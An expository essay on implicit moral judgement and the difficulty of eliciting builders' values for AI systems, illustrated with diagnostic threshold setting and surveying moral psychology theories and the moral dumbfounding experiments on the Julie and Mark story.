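# Implicit moral judgement and the difficulty of eliciting values from the people who build AI systems

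## Values, moral judgement and elicitation in AI projects

An implicit moral judgement is a judgement that something is right or wrong, or good or bad, made by someone who cannot observe its causes or cannot fully put them into words. Such judgements matter in technology design because many design methods start by asking engineers, clients and users what they value, then try to build a system that fits the answers. If people cannot say what drives their judgements, their answers may be a poor guide to the system they would want. In artificial intelligence, a poor answer can affect many cases, since a setting that a few people choose once applies to every case the system handles.

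### Setting a threshold

Suppose a team is building software for a pathology laboratory. The software examines microscope images of cells and gives each cell a risk score between 0 and 1. The team has to set the threshold above which the software flags a cell as diseased. Any threshold will produce errors. If it is low, the software flags many healthy cells (false positives), and if it is high, the software misses diseased cells (false negatives). These errors harm different people. A false negative hurts the patient who has the disease, while a false positive hurts a healthy person, who may go through a biopsy or needless treatment. False positives also take up pathologists' time, so other patients wait longer.

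In *Elicitation of situated values*, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011) retell a case from the ethics of medical imaging. They point out that the designer usually sets the threshold for flagging disease, and that designers with different values would set it differently. Medical research can supply the expected number of errors of each kind and their effects on health, but not how many healthy people it is worth alarming to catch one more case of disease. Any threshold implies some such "exchange rate", a term used in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans.

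The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows its clinical teams what would happen at several alert thresholds and lets them choose, as Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. In their hypothetical example, a model scores 930 cases over ten months, and 205 of them have the outcome that doctors want to catch. At a threshold of 0.192, the model raises 494 alerts, 340 of them false, and misses 51 cases. At 0.586, it raises 72 alerts, 33 of them false, and misses 166 cases. A team that moves from the lower threshold to the higher one avoids 307 false alarms but misses 115 more cases. The choice also depends on what happens after an alert. If each one calls in a palliative care specialist and specialists are scarce, the team may accept more misses.

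In other projects, the threshold comes from habit rather than from someone looking at the numbers and choosing. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a review of models that predict acute confusion in hospital patients, lists one study that fixed the threshold at 0.50, several that flagged a set top percentage of patients, and some that reported no threshold at all. Several more used the Youden index, which adds the share of sick patients the model flags to the share of healthy patients it does not flag. They set the threshold where this sum is highest. Because the index gives a percentage point of either share the same weight, using it implicitly makes a judgement about how the harm of missing sick patients compares with the harm of flagging healthy ones.

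Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, note that clinical guidelines commonly apply one conventional threshold to all patients, even though the best threshold can differ between groups. The best threshold can also differ between tasks. Screening for breast cancer usually aims to miss few tumours, whereas a doctor deciding whether to give blood thinners for a suspected clot in the lung may worry more about treating someone who has no clot. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) gives both examples, and finds that the medical language models it tests have an implicit threshold of 0.5, which is often a poor choice. Such a threshold implies a value judgement that nobody has stated and perhaps nobody has consciously made.

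### Values and their neighbours

A value is a person's conception of what is good or important, which guides judgement and choice. Privacy and fairness are values, and on this broad definition so are comfort and efficiency. A moral judgement is narrower and more immediate. It is a verdict that an act, a person or an arrangement is right, wrong, good or bad. An engineer on the cell project holds a value if she believes that patients' safety comes first, and makes a moral judgement when she sees a missed cancer in the test results and thinks releasing the software would be wrong.

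Writers on AI often conflate values with goals and preferences. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) noticed this in their review of 172 research articles, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, and propose distinguishing the terms. Values are the most general and abstract of the three. People form goals when they pursue their values in a particular setting, and preferences are priorities between options.

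In the cell project, a goal might be to catch 95 of every 100 diseased cells in the test images by the spring. The team can reach this goal and be done with it, which is not true of a value such as patients' safety. Pommeranz and colleagues add that violating a value may be morally wrong, whereas falling short of a goal is not wrong in itself. If the software catches only 93 diseased cells in 100, the team has missed its goal, and if it hides the shortfall from the hospital, it also violates the value of honesty.

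A norm is a rule about what people must, may or must not do, and values justify it. For example, the norm "A pathologist must review every flagged cell before anyone tells the patient" rests on the value of safety. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) describe how designers turn a value into norms, and the norms into technical requirements.

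A preference ranks options, as when the engineer would rather have twenty false alarms than one missed disease. Her colleague may care about patients just as much but have the opposite preference, because he has seen needless biopsies harm people. Agreement on a value therefore doesn't settle which option people will prefer. Different values can also lead to the same behaviour, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) observes. Two hospital managers might both vote for a low threshold, one out of concern for patients and the other out of fear of lawsuits.

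### Stakeholders and elicitation

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, commissions, uses or is affected by a system. Design researchers distinguish direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect ones, who are affected by it without using it. When a pathologist uses a system to examine a patient's cells, the pathologist is a direct stakeholder and the patient is an indirect one. The next patient in the queue is also an indirect stakeholder, but is easy to forget. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed at the University of Washington, is a method for bringing human values into technology from the start of a project. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviews 37 studies that apply this method to AI. Most of the studies contain little explanation of how the researchers identified stakeholders.

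Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to reveal their values, whether by asking them or by observing their judgements and choices. Medical researchers have used a numerical form of it for decades. In one technique, the standard gamble, a researcher asks a patient to choose between living for some years in poor health for certain and taking a treatment that restores normal health with probability *p* and otherwise kills. The researcher varies *p* until the patient has no preference, and uses that value to measure how much the patient values life in the poorer state. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe the technique in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* and warn that such methods are sensitive to framing and miss some of what people weigh when the illness is real.

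### How builders' values reach the product

Builders are the stakeholders who make the system, and they include more than programmers. In the cell project, they include the manager who sets the error target, the pathologists who label the training images and whoever writes the pathologists' instructions. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they include hired raters who compare answers so that further training can steer the model towards the ones they prefer. A small group of raters can have a large effect. Yu and colleagues report that OpenAI refined InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, with the help of only about 40 contractors.

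The threshold is the most visible point at which a builder's values enter, but the training data have already partly determined which cases it will flag. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains an algorithm to select returns for extra scrutiny by copying the decisions of experienced civil servants. The algorithm may learn the officials' biases as well as their skill. In the laboratory, if the pathologists who labelled the images tended to call doubtful cells diseased, the software will give doubtful cells high scores, and a threshold of 0.5 will flag more of them than if stricter pathologists had labelled the images.

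Even a short formula can reflect value judgements through its data and inputs. Yu and colleagues describe the standard equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test, which researchers fitted mostly to Black and White participants. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment had made the estimate more accurate, but critics objected that it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant and that it treated race as biology. A national task force eventually recommended a version without race. Putting accuracy first was a value judgement, although it probably looked like a technical one at the time.

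Labelling instructions act indirectly, by limiting in advance what labellers can record. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes annotation companies that tell workers to sort clients' images into a fixed set of race categories, with "Ambiguous" as the last resort. A worker who thinks the categories are wrong has nowhere to record that. An instruction to the pathologists such as "when in doubt, mark the cell as diseased" would have a similar effect, biasing the software towards false alarms before anyone had discussed a threshold.

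Even the public documentation of AI systems leaves some value judgements unstated. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the documentation of six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All the developers named helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as aims, though their wording varied. The documents often left it unclear who had chosen these aims, and they rarely specified which should take priority when two conflicted. Where a specification leaves such a gap, someone later in development fills it, such as a rater comparing two answers or an engineer weighting the data, and may not notice that they are making a choice.

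### The argument from implicit judgement

An obvious remedy is for the team to interview its engineers, the pathologists and some patients about which error they consider worse, and to set the threshold accordingly. There is a short argument for doubting this remedy.

1. Much moral judgement comes from processes that the person judging cannot observe.
2. Asked for reasons or values, the person gives an account that may not match what moved the judgement.
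3. Interviews, surveys and value lists collect such accounts.
4. So the values that a project collects may misstate what the person would endorse in the cases the system will meet.

Suppose an interviewer asks the engineer whether it matters more to catch disease or to avoid false alarms. She says catching disease, because of patients' safety. The interviewer notes "safety" and the team lowers the threshold. Six months later, she reads the files of healthy people whom the hospital called back for biopsies, and she decides the new threshold is wrong. Her answer in the interview was sincere, but a news story about a missed cancer, or the order in which the interviewer mentioned the two errors, may have shaped it. If she was unaware of that influence, she could not have reported it, and "safety" was an easy reason to give.

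People who work on design methods have raised parts of this concern without drawing on the psychology. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, object that existing approaches depend on ready-made lists of values and on people's ability to state their values, although values are often tacit and depend on context. Umbrello and van de Poel concede that stakeholders "may fail to articulate important values". Pommeranz and colleagues suspect that people who rank values without a real situation in front of them may report whatever comes to mind first.

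Cociancig and Heuer found that stakeholders were consulted through methods such as interviews, focus groups, workshops and surveys, but that most values in the 37 studies had originally come from the literature or the researchers' own outlook. A participant who receives a finished list can only react to its wording. One such list, in an appendix to *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of people who work on AI agents, defines a safe system as one that "performs reliably and safely". Two engineers could both rank that value first and still disagree about how safe a system must be.

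The argument's conclusion is about what a person would endorse, which may not be what caused the judgement. A tired pathologist may pass over more doubtful cells at the end of a shift. Tiredness then helps to explain her verdicts, but she would not defend it as a value, and nobody should want the software to reproduce its effects. Finding the hidden cause of a judgement is therefore different from finding a value.

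An account can misstate a value only if the person already has a settled one. De Ninno and colleagues, who draw on anthropology, doubt that people always do. On the view they adopt, values often stay unspoken until people face uncertainty or conflict, and people then work out a ranking at least partly in response to the situation, rather than just uncovering one they already had. The engineer may never have considered how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed disease. A better interview could come closer to her view if she nevertheless had a settled one. But if she had none until the interviewer asked, the interview had nothing to misstate, and the team must instead decide what she should have seen, and how long she should have had to think, before her answer set the number.

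## What makes a moral judgement implicit

The first premise of the argument is that much moral judgement comes from processes that the person judging cannot observe. Psychologists who call a judgement implicit may mean this, or they may mean that it was quick and effortless, or that the person has trouble putting it into words. These properties often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

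### Speed, hidden causes and missing words

A pathologist sees a colleague change the date on a laboratory report and judges at once, without effort, that this is wrong. She still knows what prompted her judgement, and she can explain to an interviewer that a false date might mislead the doctor treating the patient.

A slow judgement can have a hidden cause. Suppose a hospital committee spends a month considering two pathologists who each skipped a required second look at a slide. One missed a cancer, while the other's slide was healthy. The committee recommends a harsher penalty for the pathologist who missed the cancer, but its report mentions only carelessness, which was the same in both cases. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, reviews a good deal of evidence that people blame a careless act more when it ends badly. The outcome may have swayed the committee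 without its members realising, even though they took their time and wrote clearly.

Someone can also think at length, know what is bothering her, and still be unable to describe it. A nurse spends an evening thinking about how a doctor broke bad news to a family. She is sure his manner was the problem, because she has heard him give similar news on other days and had no objection. But she can't describe the manner well enough for a trainee to avoid it, and could only point to examples.

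Guglielmo separates the information that guides a moral judgement from the mental process that turns it into a verdict. People observe little of the process, even when they do something as simple as recognising a face. The information matters more to a team that wants to know what people value. The pathologist could not observe the process in herself, but she knew that the false date had influenced her, while the committee did not know that the outcome had influenced them.

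Implicit bias is an automatic association or evaluation attached to a social group, such as a tendency to link men with science. Researchers usually infer it from indirect measures, such as how fast a person sorts faces and words. It differs from an implicit moral judgement because it is a standing tendency rather than a verdict on a case, and it need not concern right and wrong. It can be one hidden cause of a moral judgement, for example if the committee was harsher because the pathologist was foreign. People often disown a bias when they learn of it, but they may fully endorse an implicit moral judgement after learning its cause.

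The nurse's difficulty is closer to what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example of recognising a face. An experienced pathologist may likewise see that a cell is diseased without being able to say how. But knowledge has to be correct, and a judgement that is hard to put into words may be mistaken. Further tests can show that the pathologist was right about the cell, but no laboratory test can show that the nurse was right about the doctor.

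### Reasoning before or after the verdict

For decades, the leading view in moral psychology was that people reach moral judgements by conscious reasoning, which emotions can influence but not replace. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied this reasoning by interviewing people about their answers to moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to break into a pharmacy to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg found six increasingly sophisticated levels of reasoning about such cases. Children first judge actions by the consequences for themselves. As they learn to see a situation from other people's point of view, they move on to conventional moral reasoning, and some later go beyond convention.

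Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, quotes Kohlberg and colleagues' description of moral reasoning as "the conscious process of using ordinary moral language". If they were right, people can report why they judged as they did, because the reasons they consciously considered caused their judgements. Interviews would then be a good way to learn those reasons.

Haidt objects that reasons can accompany a verdict without having come before it. In one study, people who thought that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and the researchers took the belief to explain the judgement. But someone who already felt that abortion was wrong might have adopted the belief to support that feeling, and the interviews could not show which came first.

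In Haidt's alternative, the social intuitionist model, a moral intuition is a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of liking or disliking and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning has steps, and the person is conscious of at least some of them. Haidt counts both intuition and reasoning as forms of cognition, so he does not treat the distinction as one between emotion and thought.

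An example can show the model's six links. An engineer on the cell project hears that a colleague removed the hardest images from the test set, which made the software look more accurate. She immediately feels that this is dishonest (the intuitive judgement link). When her manager asks what is wrong with it, she searches for arguments to support the verdict she already has (post hoc reasoning). If her arguments persuade him, Haidt's explanation is that they triggered a new intuition, perhaps by making him picture a patient whose cancer the software would miss (reasoned persuasion). Her teammates, who like and trust her, begin to disapprove as soon as they hear that she does (social persuasion).

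The remaining two links allow private thought to change a judgement, though Haidt expects this to be less common. In the reasoned judgement link, the engineer works out by logic that her intuition was wrong, say because the removed images were all duplicates. A strong intuition may persist even though she now states a different conclusion. In the private reflection link, she imagines being in her colleague's place with a deadline the next morning, and feels sympathy that competes with her disapproval. She may go with the stronger feeling or apply a principle to choose between them.

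On this model, the engineer can report her verdict and how she feels about it. Her reasons are less reliable evidence, because she assembled them afterwards to support her verdict and they may not match what moved her. Haidt and two colleagues had earlier asked people in the United States and Brazil about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. How much they said watching such an act would bother them predicted their judgements better than their claims about harm did. Haidt also relies on interviews in which people showed what is known as moral dumbfounding, running out of reasons but keeping their verdict, though critics dispute what these interviews show.

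If Haidt is right, interviews also affect what they measure. An interviewer who challenges every answer makes people reason far more than they usually do, which may give the false impression that moral judgement is mostly reasoning. People adjust to their audience too. In one experiment Haidt cites, participants knew the views of a partner with whom they expected to discuss an issue, and they shifted their stated attitude towards the partner's before the discussion began. An engineer who knows what her manager thinks of false alarms might do the same.

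Haidt called the model a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of the evidence came from outside morality. Most of the moral examples were also taboo violations, which provoke strong feelings. A trade-off between false alarms and missed disease may provoke much weaker ones, and Haidt allows reasoning more influence where the initial intuition is weak. The model therefore gives less cause to doubt an engineer's reasons for a threshold than most people's reasons for condemning incest.

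### Two processes, or one

In their dual-process theory, the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues gave reasoning a larger role, but only in some judgements. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review by Quinlan and Cohen (2025), describes the two dilemmas the theory grew out of. In the switch dilemma, a runaway train is heading for five workmen, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop the train only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into its path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, yet people approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man.

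Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a fast emotional reaction against doing it, while slower conscious reasoning compares five deaths with one and favours pushing. People who approve of pushing have to overcome the emotion. Pulling a lever provokes little emotion, so the comparison of numbers usually prevails. Researchers call the choice that harms fewer people utilitarian, whatever the person's reason for it. They call refusing to make that choice deontological, after the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences.

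In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of people considering such cases. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas then associated with emotion, and dilemmas like the switch produced more in areas associated with working memory. Participants were also slow to approve of acts like pushing the man.

The theory predicts that people can report the basis of some judgements but not others. Someone who pulls the lever has consciously compared the numbers and can say so, whereas someone who refuses to push can report a strong reaction but may have thought of the principle they cite only afterwards. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) note in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* that Greene has even described the philosophical defence of moral rules as a rationalisation of emotional intuition.

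The evidence for this division has weakened. Other researchers re-examined the 2001 response times and found that the predicted pattern of slow approvals disappeared without a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the act. In another experiment that Quinlan and Cohen review, participants gave the first answer that came to mind and then a second one after thinking. About 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times and only about 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian, so most people who ended with the utilitarian choice had started with it.

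If utilitarian choices depend on effortful reasoning, a distracting task should make them slower or rarer. Greene and colleagues tested this by having participants watch for the digit 5 in a moving stream while they read the dilemmas. The task slowed utilitarian choices but did not make them less frequent. In a later study of more than 1,400 people, neither a distracting task nor time pressure affected how often people chose the utilitarian option.

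*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 731 effects from 139 studies, finds a small effect in the direction Greene predicted (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). If 50% of people gave the deontological answer after reflecting, this odds ratio would mean that about 54% gave it when relying on intuition. An effect this small is little help in telling how any one person reached a verdict. Single studies can also find the opposite effect. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), participants with a demanding second task made more utilitarian choices in dilemmas about taking an action, but the task made no difference in dilemmas about not acting.

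One explanation is that intuition can favour either side. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people who gave deontological answers were less confident when the utilitarian answer conflicted with theirs, even while they were doing a demanding second task. They seem to have noticed the other side of the dilemma without much deliberation. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) describes a brain-imaging study that added dilemmas in which the deontological answer is counterintuitive, such as refusing to lie even to prevent harm. The researchers first asked 18 people for unreflective judgements and counted an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. The differences in brain activity depended almost entirely on whether an answer was intuitive, not on whether it was utilitarian.

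Cheung and colleagues asked 380 people how they had decided in realistic dilemmas. Participants who said they had relied on rules tended to say they had relied less on intuition (a correlation of −0.31), the reverse of what a simple version of Greene's theory implies. Those who reported weighing costs and benefits tended to report deliberating (0.68), but also using intuition (0.37). These results are hard to interpret here because the scale depends on people knowing how they decided, and someone who made up a rule after the fact would also report having followed one.

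Quinlan and Cohen object to inferring a process from a choice at all. The inference works only if people use only these two kinds of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same choice, and people never make mistakes in using either. Otherwise, an even split between the two choices could mean that half the participants reasoned one way and half the other, or that everyone guessed. Quinlan and Cohen also call the theory unfalsifiable, which is hard to reconcile with their own list of results that contradict it, but their objection to the inference doesn't depend on that claim.

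Some recent work questions whether intuition and deliberation are separate processes. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked 128 people to decide intuitively or deliberately in a non-moral task, and found that a single model could account for both kinds of decision. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) argues from the case of a German police chief who had to decide whether to threaten a kidnapper with torture to find a child. It holds that feeling and reason both contribute to a judgement about such a case, and that their contributions differ only in degree.

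Someone collecting values therefore cannot tell from a verdict how well the person can explain it. A pathologist who wants the threshold that harms the fewest patients may have compared the numbers, or may have had a quick feeling and found the numbers later.

### Actions, victims and habits

Fiery Cushman kept two processes but divided them differently. His theory borrows from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from rewards and penalties. One process attaches a value directly to a type of action. A child who gets into trouble for hitting others comes to feel that hitting is bad, and the feeling remains even where hitting would do no harm. The other process uses what the person knows about the situation to predict and value the outcomes of each option. Pushing a man resembles actions that people have learned to avoid, but few people have learned to attach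 a value to pulling a railway lever.

On Cushman's account, people should be able to name the action that repels them and the outcomes they expect. But they may not be able to say how the action came to repel them, because they learned the aversion over many occasions that they have mostly forgotten. An engineer might feel that deleting patient records is wrong even when the records are spare copies. If a colleague asks her why, she may cite a risk of losing data, even though no such risk exists in this case.

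Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality explains moral judgement with a single template instead of two processes. An act seems immoral to the extent that it looks like an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. People perceive harm intuitively, and they can differ over what they see as harmful. A participant who condemns cleaning a toilet with the flag may see damage to the nation where the researcher sees none.

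If Schein and Gray are right, people can name a victim and a harm, and that harm at least partly caused their judgement, though they may not know why they see harm where others do not. Haidt would treat the same answer ("someone could get hurt") as an argument that came after the judgement, so the answer alone doesn't show which theory is right. In the cell project, a missed cancer has an obvious victim, while some of the harm from a false alarm is spread across everyone whose appointment it delays. Dyadic morality predicts that people will disapprove less of the false alarm, even if they agree in principle that delays matter.

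McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* that calling something morally wrong works like any other act of sorting, and they reject the idea that all immoral acts fit one template. When packing a suitcase, for example, someone who rarely travels has to think about each item, while a frequent traveller packs almost automatically. Similarly, a person learns that particular acts are wrong in particular circumstances, and repetition makes the sorting habitual. Someone who has learned that hitting people is wrong and that kicking people is wrong may group the two as causing harm to people, and later extend the group to include harm to animals. Very general categories like this can form the basis of what people call their values. They look like rules, but the person did not necessarily reach the individual judgements by applying a rule.

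Context affects the sorting too. McHugh and colleagues expect people to be more lenient towards a close friend who takes office equipment home than towards a colleague who does the same, and cite studies in which people judged those close to them more leniently than strangers. They also argue, against Greene and Cushman, that so many details of context affect moral judgements that no single division between two processes seems able to explain them all. For example, people distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect, even when the action and the number of deaths are the same.

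On this account, what people can report depends on what they have practised. People who have often argued about whether a kind of act is wrong have also practised giving reasons. If everyone around them condemns the act and changes the subject, as often happens with incest, the verdict becomes automatic without the reasons ever developing. The same may be true of professional judgements. Pathologists who have spent years discussing missed cancers, and much less time discussing needless biopsies, would find it easier to explain their views on missed cancers. An interviewer could then wrongly conclude that they care more about avoiding missed cancers than needless biopsies.

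### Learned intuitions and the effects of reasoning

Most of these theories allow for judgements that people cannot explain. The philosopher Peter Railton (2014) argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* that such judgements can still be reasonable, because intuitions can be learned and can respond to reasons. On Railton's account, feelings belong to a system that keeps learning from experience and adjusts its expectations when events contradict them. A nurse who has seen many families receive bad news may have learned what helps and what hurts them, and her unease about the doctor may reflect this even if she cannot put it into words.

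Whether an intuition deserves trust depends on how good the person's experience was. Builders often lack the experience that would correct their intuitions. An engineer who sets the threshold at which software refers people for biopsies seldom meets the healthy people it refers, so she may never see the evidence against her sense of what is acceptable. *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024) provides experimental evidence that moral decisions can change with feedback. Its 387 participants faced a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule conflicted with a weighing of costs and benefits, and the consequences of their earlier choices influenced how they made later ones.

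Some intuitions may also result from earlier reasoning. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine (2006) argues against Haidt that private reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement, and that conclusions people once reached by reasoning can become automatic. A doctor who thought hard about patient consent as a student may now object immediately to a missing consent form. If she remembers the old argument, she can accurately explain a judgement that took her less than a second, though a study of her reaction time would not show that she can.

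In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May goes further, arguing that moral judgement depends mainly on reasoning, much of which is unconscious. People draw inferences about harm, intention and fairness without noticing the steps, just as they follow the grammar of a sentence. May also argues that feelings unrelated to the case, such as disgust at a bad smell, have little effect on moral judgements. He concedes that the reasoning is often hidden but denies that this makes it arbitrary.

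Conscious reasoning may also change some judgements, though the experimental evidence is mixed. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene (2012) reported in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* that people made more utilitarian judgements after solving puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a second experiment, participants read a story about consensual incest between siblings, along with an argument that it was acceptable. Those who read a strong argument and had time to think about it were more accepting than those who read a weak one. Two preregistered replications by Jan Herec and colleagues (2022) did not reproduce the effect of reflection on judgements.

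More recently, Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. The finding counts against the idea that reflection mainly favours the greater good, and against any version of Haidt's model in which private reasoning hardly ever matters. It also poses a problem for interviewers, because asking for reasons may change the judgement they want to record.

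### How much of the premise survives

Kohlberg's view implies that the premise is false of any judgement that someone has consciously reasoned out, while Haidt's implies that it is true of most everyday moral judgement, except where intuitions are weak or conflict. Greene's theory would limit it mainly to judgements that an emotional reaction decides, but the tests give little support for sorting judgements this way. Cushman's account implies that people know which action feels wrong but cannot observe how it came to feel wrong. On Schein and Gray's account, people know what harm they perceive, but how they come to perceive it is largely hidden from them. McHugh and colleagues' account implies that the answer varies with the topic and with how often the person has had to defend a view on it. Railton and May can accept most of the premise, since a process that nobody observes may still respond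 to good reasons.

The premise therefore holds on every account except Kohlberg's, but often only as the modest claim that people do not observe how they reach their verdicts. That does not show that interviews mislead, since the pathologist who objected to the false date could not observe how she reached her verdict and still explained it correctly. The argument works only if people are fairly often wrong about which features of a case influenced them. The theories disagree about how often this happens, and finding out requires comparing the reasons people give with what changes their judgements.

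## Moral dumbfounding and its critics

Moral dumbfounding occurs when people still judge an act wrong after running out of reasons for the judgement. Haidt opened his 2001 paper on social intuitionism with an example. In dumbfounding experiments, an interviewer points out that the reason a person gave doesn't apply to the case. The person ought to become less sure of the verdict if that reason produced it, but a verdict that came first may survive while they look for other reasons. Psychologists still disagree about whether the people in these experiments have no reasons or have only stopped giving them.

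### The sibling story

The example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday together in France. One night they decide to have sex. She is already on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The question is whether what they did was OK.

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, put this story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia. A second story, also about an act meant to be offensive but harmless, described a woman in a pathology laboratory who cooks and eats a piece of a donated body. For comparison, the students discussed Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma and did two tasks with no moral content. In one, the interviewer dipped a sterilised cockroach in a glass of juice and invited the student to drink it.

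The interviewer played devil's advocate. When students mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception. When they said the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that no harm had been done, and when they called the act disgusting, the interviewer replied that this did not make it wrong. Many students ended up saying they knew the act was wrong but couldn't explain why. The share who said it was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end, so 68% still disapproved. The students defended their verdicts on Heinz better than those on the two offensive stories.

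The 68% figure, which some writers treat as the rate of dumbfounding, may include students who kept the verdict and had a reason for it. McHugh (2018) points out in *It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!* that the researchers never said how many students they considered dumbfounded or which response would have qualified. The study was published only as a departmental report, and for almost two decades it was the main evidence for a phenomenon that many theories of moral judgement were meant to explain.

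Haidt and Björklund later described a follow-up in which half the participants also had to do a distracting task. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, the distraction increased dumbfounding but did not change people's verdicts or make them easier to persuade. This fits the idea that people reach the verdict first and find the reasons separately. It also fits the simpler explanation that distracted people have more trouble putting the reasons they already have into words.

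### Students who did not believe the story

A rebuttal removes someone's reason only if they believe the rebuttal. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued that the contraception is a red herring because the real danger is to the siblings' relationship. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable they found the story's reassuring details. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (average rating 83). They were more doubtful that the two would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25) and that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of these four below 40.

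Haidt could reply that the interviewer's rebuttals were meant to remove such doubts. Royzman and colleagues therefore interviewed 28 other students, using the 2000 procedure with some changes. Students who disapproved could choose reasons from a printed list and add their own. The list distinguished harm that would happen from harm that could have happened. They could also say they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer then read out a rebuttal, saying at the end that it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked again for their verdict and reasons.

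Of the 28 students, 21 disapproved. Two of them said at once that they had no strong reason, and the interviewer did not read them the rebuttal. None of the 19 who heard it changed their minds, but 13 now said they had no strong reason, making 15 in all. The average number of reasons students chose from the list fell from about two to 0.3. Some frowned or said they were confused. An interviewer in 2000 would probably have concluded that most of them were dumbfounded.

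On the last page of the booklet, all 21 participants said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 also said they could not believe that it would leave the relationship unaffected. They still had the doubts that the rebuttal was supposed to remove, but most had stopped giving them as reasons.

They also dropped reasons that the rebuttal did not address. A person can condemn drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely, and can likewise think the siblings took a terrible risk even though it turned out well. Yet the average number of "could have harmed" reasons fell from 0.95 to 0.14. Ten students had added reasons of their own about rules, such as that incest is immoral in itself. Seven of them later said they had no strong reason, although the interviewer had talked only about harm.

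The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, and all of them agreed they should not have dropped their reasons. Some could not explain why they had. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless. These explanations also came after the event, so anyone who distrusts people's accounts of their verdicts should be wary of them. But the students had recorded their doubts about harm before anyone asked about the inconsistency, so those doubts do not depend on the explanations.

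It is less clear that the doubts caused the verdicts. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have first decided that the act was wrong and then inferred that it must do harm, as people in other experiments seem to. In that case, Haidt could be right that the verdict came first. But a student who sincerely expects the siblings to suffer has a reason to disapprove, wherever that expectation came from, and so is not dumbfounded.

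### Four interviews

To find people who really had no reason, Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students three surveys over a semester. In the first, 68% said that what the siblings did was not OK. In the second, four weeks later, students said whether they could believe that the act would do no harm. They also chose whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt or wrong even if nobody does. The gap made students less likely to adjust their beliefs to defend their earlier verdict.

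Only 14 of the 53 believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable. By their own standards, these 14 had no grounds for condemning the siblings, but four had done so anyway. The researchers interviewed those four, showed them their earlier answers and asked them to revise any they wished to.

One woman changed her verdict on the siblings. Another kept her verdict and gave up the principle that harmless violations are acceptable. One man explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, and that he himself did not. The other man did disapprove, and he agreed that his answers were inconsistent but could not or would not change any of them. Royzman and colleagues count him as the only dumbfounded person among the 53 (1.9%).

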